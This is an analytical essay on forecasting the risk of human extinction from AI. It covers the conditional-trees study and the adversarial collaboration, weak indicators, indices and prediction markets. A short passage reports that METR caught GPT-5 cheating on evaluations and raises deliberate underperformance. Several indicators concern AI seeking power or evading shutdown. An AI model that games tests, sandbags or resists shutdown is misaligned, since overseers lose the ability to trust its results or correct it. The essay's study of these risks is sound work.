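The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study between May 2022 and October 2023. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk. They had hoped for a balance of views, but recruited through their funder and their own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The researchers added three superforecasters with estimates below 10% to represent the view that the risk is lower.

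Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained conditional trees in ten minutes or less, then asked for a probability for the ultimate question. Interviewees then listed indicators, which were events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise their estimate. They chose the best one and gave their new probability if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

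Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events despite the 10% rule. The interviewers did not ask how likely each event was, which they later regretted. Without those estimates, no one could tell whether a suggestion was more like Indicator 1 or Indicator 2.

The three interviewers and five colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions, a few of which they never finished drafting. They tried to keep each original idea while making the question easy to resolve, and they adjusted thresholds that made one answer too likely. One expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The writers left out the inadequate response and listed five conditions, any one of which would count if it occurred by 2030. One is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking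 part in a national election. Another is that they cut at least 1% of a country's population off from a substantial part of their money for a year.

That omission may affect the direction of the shift. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that experts thought extinction much more likely after such a "warning shot". The incident could also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. The Institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a strong reaction. In the Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, worried participants said that warning shots with many deaths would lower their estimates. Keeping the response in the question would make it a less ambiguous sign of danger.

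### Choosing and rating the best questions

Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators stood in for the worried experts, who had less time to spare. The researchers used both groups' answers to pick the questions for the main survey. To check the filter, they also included two questions chosen at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half.

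The filter worked badly for the experts. On the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the ratings that real experts later gave. The filter also wasn't reliable for the superforecasters. When the researchers brought back two questions that had failed it, one of them got the highest score of all.

For the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, estimating the chance that the indicator would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. Eleven experts did the same for three or six questions each, so each question had four to six experts. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25%, and the experts put it at about 17%.

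The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The researchers' own 2030 questions scored nine times as high on average (*p*-value 0.025). Their questions for 2050 to 2070 scored 11 times as high as the platforms' later questions, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p*-value 0.10). Nine of their 13 rated questions scored higher than all ten from the platforms. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

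The table shows the study's highest-scoring indicators. The scores are percentages of the maximum value of information, and the multiplier is the average factor by which a superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk would change if the event happened.

| Indicator | Due | Chance (superforecasters) | Multiplier (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
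| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI that has sought power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
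| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No capable AI system shows good signs of alignment | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

### What the scores are worth

The event in the second row has a 16% chance of happening and an average multiplier of 13. But it can multiply a consistent forecaster's estimate by at most 1/0.16, or about six, because the risk from cases where the event happens can't exceed the total risk. The first row has the same problem. These averages combine people with very different answers, and nobody could consistently hold both the probability and the multiplier in either row.

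McCaslin and colleagues explain that the score in the second row comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. That answer alone scored 25% of the maximum. On average, the other seven would not have changed their estimates. Without that one person, the indicator's score falls from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage of the 2030 questions falls to roughly sixfold. The top-scoring indicator also ranks first because of a single strong opinion.

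McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable for deciding what to study next, but a commissioner who can fund only a few indicators should probably prefer those that several people found useful. Among the superforecasters, the pathogen question had the broadest support for 2030. The power-seeking question had the broadest support for the later dates, and it beat its rivals 87% of the time when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group, so the exact order means very little.

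The comparison with the platforms is also biased toward the interviews. The researchers selected most of their interview questions for high scores, with help from the same eight people who then rated them. They chose the platform questions for popularity, and platform users generally aren't looking for indicators of extinction. The two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, against an average of 0.12% for the platform questions, so much of the advantage may come from filtering. A fairer test would filter the researchers' full list of 265 platform questions in the same way.

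Even a ninefold advantage is small in absolute terms, an increase from about 0.1% of the maximum to about 1.2%. The experts' best 2030 indicator should remove only about 1% of their uncertainty.

The experts expected to learn much more from later events. Questions about 2050 to 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.6% for those about 2030, a statistically significant difference. But an indicator can score well by nearly repeating the ultimate question. If nobody has managed to align a capable AI system by 2070, that is close to what the experts fear, and it leaves little time to act. Value of information doesn't account for how early the information arrives, so a commissioner should rank indicators separately by date.

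The two groups also interpreted some events differently. The lack of an aligned system by 2070 would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half on average, but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built human-level AI. Asking separately whether such a system exists and whether it is aligned would have shown whether this explanation is right.

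Indicators can overlap, so their scores can't just be added together. The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four indicators: the million deaths, the lockout, the pathogens and the power-seeking system. The average estimate of the seven who replied would be about 11 times as high if all four happened, and about a third of its present level if none did.

### What happened on the public platforms

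In August 2024 the Institute put the ultimate question and four indicators on Metaculus, partly to collect more forecasts than eight people could provide. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes the series, which also pairs each indicator with the ultimate question so that forecasters can fill in both branches. The account lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* By late October 2025 it had 76 forecasters and stood at 2%. The indicators attracted fewer people:

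- Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) had 29 forecasters and no comments in November 2025. The crowd gave it 40%, compared with 33% from the study's superforecasters and 17% from its experts.
- Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is the lockout question. In January 2025 it had 16 forecasters and stood at 7.9%, while the study's experts had given it 37%. In December 2025, about five traders put Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* at 34%.
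- Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is the power-seeking question. In October 2024 it had 12 forecasters and stood at 70%. The study's superforecasters had said 38%.
- Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is based on the indicator about mass deaths and an ineffective response. It had 22 forecasters in December 2024 and 34 by the following October, when it stood at 80%.

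By contrast, one of the ordinary questions on the researchers' list, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, had 136 forecasters in January 2025. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that complex, technical questions would be less fun to forecast.

The last question in the list differs from the indicator that the superforecasters rated. They gave a 6% chance to a million deaths followed by an ineffective response. The Metaculus version assumes the deaths and covers only the response, so its 80% isn't the probability of both. Comparing the two figures directly would make the Metaculus crowd seem far more alarmed than it was.

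Manifold's conditional forecasts, which are supposed to supply the branches of the tree, contradict one another. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system and 13% if they didn't, which implies an overall risk of at least 13%. It also put the chance at 13% if deep-learning revenue kept doubling and 5% if it didn't, which implies an overall risk of at most 13%. These could agree only if the shutdown were certain not to happen and the revenue growth were certain, but a year earlier Manifold had put the chance of the shutdown at 66%, which implies an overall risk of 34%. Hardly anyone had traded on the conditional question, so nobody had corrected the forecasts. A commissioner can check any set of branches this way in a few minutes.

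None of the four indicators had resolved by May 2026. The lockout and revenue questions run until 2030 and the other two until 2050, though some could resolve as Yes sooner. Interviewees also proposed five indicators for 2026 or 2027, such as AI systems writing academic review articles and commercial apps without human help. None of these reached the main survey, so the chance of an early test was lost.

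### Ratings without a track record

The main weakness of the method is that nobody has scored the ratings. Each one combines a forecast of the indicator with two forecasts of extinction, and only the first will resolve in time to be useful. There is little evidence of long-range forecasting skill, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that there is also little research on how best to elicit conditional forecasts. Averaging eight such judgements doesn't solve either problem, especially when all eight people initially put the risk of extinction below 1%.

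Many of the superforecasters' first answers were inconsistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 0.2%, gives an indicator a 10% chance of occurring, and says the risk would be 5% if it did. That scenario alone contributes 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, which is more than the 0.2% total. The survey software flagged errors of this kind and prompted people to revise their answers. This check could not show whether the revised numbers reflected what people believed or were just the nearest ones that passed.

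Estimates can also change without any indicator resolving. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Several months of news and reflection changed these two people's estimates more than most of the indicators were expected to. Any rating of an indicator assumes that the forecaster's estimate won't change for other reasons.

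The researchers suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. This would be a useful test of whether the participants understand their own reasoning, but it would not show that they were right to change their minds.

Most commissioners lack the resources for the full procedure. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce one or two finished questions each, perhaps with language models or a paid crowd to help write and filter them. The interviewer should ask for *p*, *a* and *b* during the interview and check that they fit the person's prior. If the person thinks an event is very unlikely, the interviewer can then ask for a less dramatic version. For each indicator, the commissioner should see every rater's score as well as the average. The commissioner should also keep a few indicators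 that resolve within two years, even if they score lower, because they provide the first evidence of whether the raters are any good.

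## Checking whether the indicators can stand in for the risk

An indicator can get a good rating and still be a poor substitute for the ultimate question. Nobody can test this directly without knowing how the century turns out, but anyone commissioning forecasts can first check for four faults. People who disagree about the risk may expect the same result, the measure may be close to its maximum, somebody may be able to game it, or it may track what AI can do but not the harm it causes. Many popular AI indicators have at least one of these faults.

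### When both sides expect the same answer

In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. But the two groups agreed on many short-run questions. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, concluded that at least some of those questions had failed as predictors of existential risk. If both groups expect the same outcomes by 2030, seeing those outcomes won't show which group is right about 2100.

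If two camps with consistent forecasts agree on how likely an indicator is, they can't expect its outcome to bring their risk estimates closer in percentage points. Suppose one camp puts the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, and both give the indicator a 30% chance of happening. If it happened, the worried camp would go to 34% and the sceptics to 2.4%, widening the gap from 19 points to 31.6. If it didn't, they would go to 14% and 0.4%, narrowing the gap to 13.6 points. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 19 points. Both camps may still learn something from the outcome.

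Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of the opposite case. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Once they know whether it happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk.

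### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for real questions like Alice and Bob's in an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. To find them, the team began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

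The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four questions for forecasts of about an hour each.

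The median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Even that small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the political reaction to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The table shows six of the candidate cruxes. All figures are group medians, so a row may not describe any single participant. The researchers calculated the "if not" estimates from participants' other answers.

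| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if it happens / if not) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if it happens / if not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
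| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

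The crux in the first row was the best one for narrowing the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The concerned group's median had fallen by four times as much in two months. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, but only to 1%, while the concerned group's would be 25%.

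The bottom two rows scored zero for the median member of both groups, as did four other questions. The groups differed enormously over whether the US government would require testing, but learning the answer would not change either group's estimate of catastrophe. A good crux therefore needs more than different forecasts. The outcome will still show which group understood American politics better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 because it was right about 2030.

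The sceptics' small expected updates were partly unavoidable and don't show that they were stubborn, because a consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and they gave most of the cruxes ten minutes' thought each. They didn't forecast combinations of events, so several indicators pointing the same way might shift their estimates more than any single one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of the method.

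### What they were really disagreeing about

Each group could summarise most of the other's case, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. The one notable gap was that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. This argument mirrors the sceptics' own first argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

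The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only a little of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant still gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

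The two groups disagreed partly because they had different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the study suggested that this difference may come from the positions themselves, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Either way, measurements due by 2030 are unlikely to settle how much weight such arguments deserve.

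### Measures that hit their ceiling

An indicator also has to keep distinguishing between possible futures until it resolves, and AI benchmarks often stop doing so early. In the XPT, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, which is a small point in their favour, but the indicator was no longer useful to a commissioner who had planned to watch it into the 2030s.

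METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has repeatedly faced this problem. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR expanded the set in January but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it still had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

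A measure becomes unreliable before it fails completely. Suppose only ten tasks in a set are difficult for the best model, and it solves five of them. The standard error on that 50% success rate is about 16 percentage points, so one or two lucky attempts could noticeably change the estimated horizon.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks. It estimates that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Capabilities are getting harder to measure partly because METR compares models with skilled people, and models now usually match or beat the people it tested on its coding and optimisation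 tasks.

Growth this fast makes it very hard to set a threshold for 2030. If the pace held for four more years, the horizon would grow about 10,000-fold, to more than a century of one person's working time. It would pass a threshold of 100 hours within months, and nobody could test a threshold of 100,000 hours by timing people. Forecasts of the measure also go out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits predictions its author made on 14 January for the whole of 2026, and judges those on software engineering much too conservative about a month later.

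Errors in the human timings affect the estimated time horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. An error of that size could change how a question with a fixed deadline resolves, but it wouldn't change the general picture.

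A commissioner who still wants a benchmark for a distant date can specify what will replace it when models pass, say, 80% of the tasks. But forecasters then also have to predict how hard the replacement will be, so benchmark questions that resolve within a year or two are usually better.

### Measures that somebody can game

AI systems can game a measure themselves. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that METR detected many cases of cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, using automated review of the model's written reasoning. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model could also deliberately underperform to seem harmless. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this, but METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so an indicator based on such tests depends on the developer's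 honesty as well as the model's.

Developers can also withhold results. METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecasting question may resolve as No because the company that knows the answer published nothing.

Some of the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration would be easy to manipulate. Five named researchers could quickly make the question in the second row of the table resolve as Yes, and a friend who had bet on it might ask them to. Another strong crux was whether most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a solution to it, as judged by a panel that the concerned group chose. This is harmless in a research exercise, but if a government tied a regulation to either question,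 people would have a reason to influence the answer. Before adopting an indicator, the commissioner should ask who would gain from each answer and how hard it would be for them to bring it about.

### Capability without harm

Most AI data measure capability because it is easier to test. But a more capable system is only more dangerous if, for example, it also has harmful goals or somebody misuses it. Participants in the adversarial collaboration evidently agreed. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. If it did, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would have stayed at about 0.1% and the concerned group's at 20%. Judging by these answers, AI's solution of a Millennium Problem in 2026 should hardly have affected the argument about extinction.

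Test scores are an unreliable guide even to useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If workplace horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put them about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, which would make the lag longer. People disagree about how to interpret this gap (Newsroom America). METR found a similar difference on tasks that need judgement. Its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, although the newest models were close to the required standard and those of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

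Direct measures of harm can be as ambiguous as the warning shots in the conditional-trees study. One question that forecasters considered for an hour was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Such events would raise the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, since they would show that AI was more dangerous and society less competent than the sceptics had assumed. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 17%, compared with 23% if the events didn't happen. In an earlier ten-minute version, the events had raised that group's estimate to 37%. An analyst shouldn't put an event on a dashboard as a warning sign if a group can't settle on whether it is good or bad news.

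Regulation is also an ambiguous indicator, since a new safety law might reduce the risk but might also be a sign that something alarming has happened. The commissioner can avoid some of this confusion by asking each camp, before the forecasts begin, which answer would worry them more and why.

### Combining indicators into an index

If no single indicator is good enough, several together might be better. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) developed this idea in *Future Indices* at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They described three scenarios for how technology and security might develop over five years, including different paths for tensions between the US and China. They then broke the scenarios down into near-term predictors, chose measurable quantities for each, and collected forecasts on Foretell, CSET's crowd-forecasting platform.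 By comparing the forecasts with past trends, they could see which scenario the crowd thought the world was moving towards. CSET later used the same approach in *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship* to arbitrate between experts.

An index helps with several of the faults above. One saturated benchmark does less damage among ten components, and ten measures are harder to game than one. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere recommends the CSET report for vaguely defined subjects, but points out that its method costs more, that forecasters can find a bundle of similar questions dull, and that it doesn't clarify an idea like "disempowering humanity".

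The choice of weights can reverse the result. For example, an invented index has three components, each measured in standard deviations from its past trend. Over a year, AI capability rises by 2, serious incidents rise by 0.5, and better oversight contributes −1. With equal weights, the index rises by 0.5, so the risk seems to be growing. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60% on the same data, the index falls by 0.25.

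Economists can set the weights in a recession index by checking which measures preceded earlier recessions, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes to use in the same way. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can combine many benchmarks into one scale because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. But it measures only capability, so it can't show how much weight capability should get in an index of risk.

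An indicator's units may also be unequal. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, where each degree represents the same increase. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An index that treated the two as equal steps would overstate the progress in the first.

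Expert judgement could supply the weights, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that there would be two sets. The concerned group would give a lot of weight to alignment research. The sceptics would give it almost none and would put more weight on lethal technologies, which had no value for the median concerned participant. Averaging the two sets would produce an index that neither camp believed in, so it is more honest to calculate the index once with each camp's weights and publish both results, along with the components. If both versions move in the same direction, the commissioner learns that the direction doesn't depend on which camp's weights are used. The weights should be fixed before the data arrive, and near-duplicates, such as four coding tests, should share the weight of one component. An average can also hide a very bad result in one component when the others look good,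 so any component that would be alarming by itself needs its own threshold.

### When to stop looking

The search for a better proxy could go on indefinitely, so the commissioner should set a limit at the start. The adversarial collaboration is a reasonable guide to what more effort would achieve. About 250 ideas and eight weeks of work produced a best crux that accounted for 5% of the gap between the two camps. A smaller project might be limited to 30 candidates and one round of short forecasts from people in both camps.

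The stopping rule needs one more number, the level of risk at which the decision would change. If a safety programme is worth funding only when the risk is above 2%, then 2% is the line. The commissioner can then apply this rule:

Forecasters should discard any indicator that has hit its ceiling, that an interested party could easily influence or withhold, or whose meaning the camps can't explain. They should also discard any that won't resolve before the decision. If none of the rest has at least a one-in-ten chance, by either camp's own figures, of moving that camp's estimate across the decision threshold, they should stop looking and ask a structured panel about the ultimate question itself.

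The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, and a commissioner with a very expensive decision might accept a lower one. If the decision depends on whether the risk is above 2%, the best crux in the adversarial collaboration fails easily, because the concerned group's median would be above 20% whatever the evaluators found, and the sceptics' would be no higher than 1%. If the decision is due next month, no search is needed, because almost nothing will resolve in time. Some decisions don't depend on the gap between the two groups' forecasts. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

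Indicators that fail the rule can still serve as warnings. For example, a pair of escalating AI disasters is too unlikely to be very useful as a forecasting question, but the commissioner should decide now what to do if it happens.

With a threshold of 10%, one crux seems to meet the numerical test. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which would lower the group's median to 6%. But the crux fails the test for resistance to gaming, and it is a poll of expert opinion rather than a measurement of the world. The sceptics' two most informative questions were also about opinions, those of superforecasters in 2030. Both camps expected to learn most from what people they trusted would think after several more years of evidence. A commissioner who needs an answer sooner can ask such people now, under rules that make their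 reasoning visible and their answers comparable.

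## Choosing between a prediction market, an open platform and a closed panel

Prediction markets offer traders a chance to profit, open platforms offer volunteers points or a high rank, and closed panels pay members a fee and perhaps a prize. All three rewards encourage accuracy when a question resolves next month, but if it resolves in 2100, profits and points come too late to motivate anyone, so a commissioner has to examine what each venue offers more closely.

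| | Prediction market | Open platform | Closed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the commissioner | Nothing if people already trade the question, otherwise a subsidy | Low, plus any prizes | Fees and months of staff time |
| Speed | Minutes after news breaks | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Who can take part | Anyone with money whom the law allows | Anyone | Invited people |
| Easiest way to distort it | A large trade or a false news story | Extra accounts | Inviting people who agree |
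| Reasoning left behind | None, only a price history | Comments, if anyone writes them | Written reasons, if the organiser requires them |

### Why a market price misleads

Since nobody could collect on a contract that pays out when humanity dies, its price should be near zero whatever traders believe.

Smaller disasters distort the price too, because a dollar may not be worth the same afterwards. Suppose a trader gives a disaster a 10% chance and expects a dollar to buy half as much if it happens. A Yes share is then worth 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the trader, and a No share is worth 0.9. The two prices have to add up to a dollar, so the trader will sell Yes at anything above 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5 cents. Great abundance has the same effect. But a disaster that leaves people poor but still able to buy things makes a dollar more valuable, and traders might then pay more for Yes than its probability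 justifies, as insurance. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, which presents the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the bettors and the currency may no longer exist.

The long wait for a payout causes a separate pricing error. Suppose a trader is certain that an event won't happen within ten years. If Yes trades at *p* dollars, a No share costs 1 − *p* and pays $1 at the end. Invested at 4% a year, the same money would grow to (1 − *p*) × 1.04¹⁰, or (1 − *p*) × 1.48. Buying No is the better investment only if that comes to less than $1, so *p* must be above 32 cents. If Yes trades below that, the trader has no financial reason to push the price down.

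The table gives this threshold for other waiting times. In the last column the venue pays 3% a year on the money staked, and the trader reinvests that interest at 4%.

| Time until the contract pays | Threshold with no interest | Threshold with 3% interest |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| One year | 4 cents | 1 cent |
| Ten years | 32 cents | 11 cents |
| 74 years (the end of 2100) | 95 cents | 81 cents |

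If the venue paid the full 4% interest, the threshold would disappear, but the trader would have to trust the venue to stay in business and keep paying a competitive rate for the whole period. Interest also wouldn't solve the problem of the worthless payout.

People who want to buy Yes face the same cost. At a price of 20 cents on a ten-year contract that pays at the end and earns no interest, anyone who puts the probability between 0% and just under 30% does better by staying out. An observer can therefore learn very little from a price of 20 cents. Traders can sell early, but then they are betting on what other traders will think in a year or two, and those traders have the same problem.

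An extinction contract trades at a lower price because nobody could use the payout after extinction, and the wait for the contract to resolve stops people from correcting the price when it is too high. Nobody knows how large either effect is in a given group of traders, so a commissioner can't apply a standard adjustment.

### Attempts to repair the market

Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can bet on it if the sceptic pays the worried person now, and the worried person pays back more later if the world is still there. Suppose the sceptic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1%, the worried person puts it at 20%, and both can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the sceptic pays $100 now, both would expect to gain from any repayment between about $150 and $185.

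This is an unsecured loan, which is its main weakness. The worried person gains only by spending the money before the disaster, so there may be nothing left to repay it with. Locking the $100 away as security would remove the benefit. The borrower could offer a house as security and go on living in it, but that is a mortgage, which a bank would provide regardless of anyone's views on extinction. At 6%, a bank would charge $179 after ten years, which the worried person should already accept. If a sceptic charged more than the safe rate, part of the extra would cover the risk of default, and an outsider couldn't tell how much.

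The economist Robin Hanson suggested trading tickets to refuges instead. His post *Refuge Markets* proposes an asset that people can buy today and that stays valuable until as close as possible to the end of the world. One example is a ticket to a refuge on a particular date, whose price should go up when a disaster near that date looks more likely.

The price will also change for many other reasons. *Compare Refuge, Resort* lists several, including interest rates, general wealth, the local economy and the number of places available. Buyers may also doubt that they would reach the refuge in time or that the managers would let them in. As a partial solution, Hanson proposes subsidising a market in which people swap refuge tickets for tickets to a holiday resort. If a place in the refuge rises from two resort tickets to three, interest rates and general prosperity are unlikely to explain the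 change. The comparison doesn't remove the doubts about arriving or getting in. It also can't help with disasters that a shelter would not survive, which might include an AI system trying to kill everyone.

*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* accepts that tickets might solve the problem of collecting winnings, but argues that people are irrational about existential risks and that markets can do little to correct this. This seems right, because in quiet years people with exaggerated fears lose money on tickets and complacent people make money, as with Bob's forecasts of 0%.

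Short contracts on possible precursors avoid nearly all of these difficulties. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported such a price on 10 October. With three weeks to run, the interest traders lost on their stakes could distort the price by only a fraction of a cent. The article calls 40% far too high for investors to ignore because traders had real money at risk, but it doesn't say how much. A few executives could decide the outcome, and some of their staff might know it early. As with other indicators, even a perfect price would leave the commissioner to judge what a pause implied about catastrophe.

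*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests another option: forecasting how people will bet when they are closer to the event, on the assumption that they will know more by then. Self-resolving markets similarly pay out based on later prices or forecasts.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and they don't need a contract on extinction. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save, and so does someone who expects to be dead. Both would rather spend or borrow now, which pushes interest rates up. The standard textbook formula, with a term added for extinction, is

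real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1 and investors come to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, the real rate should rise by about eight percentage points. If no such rise appears, investors as a group probably don't expect explosive growth soon.

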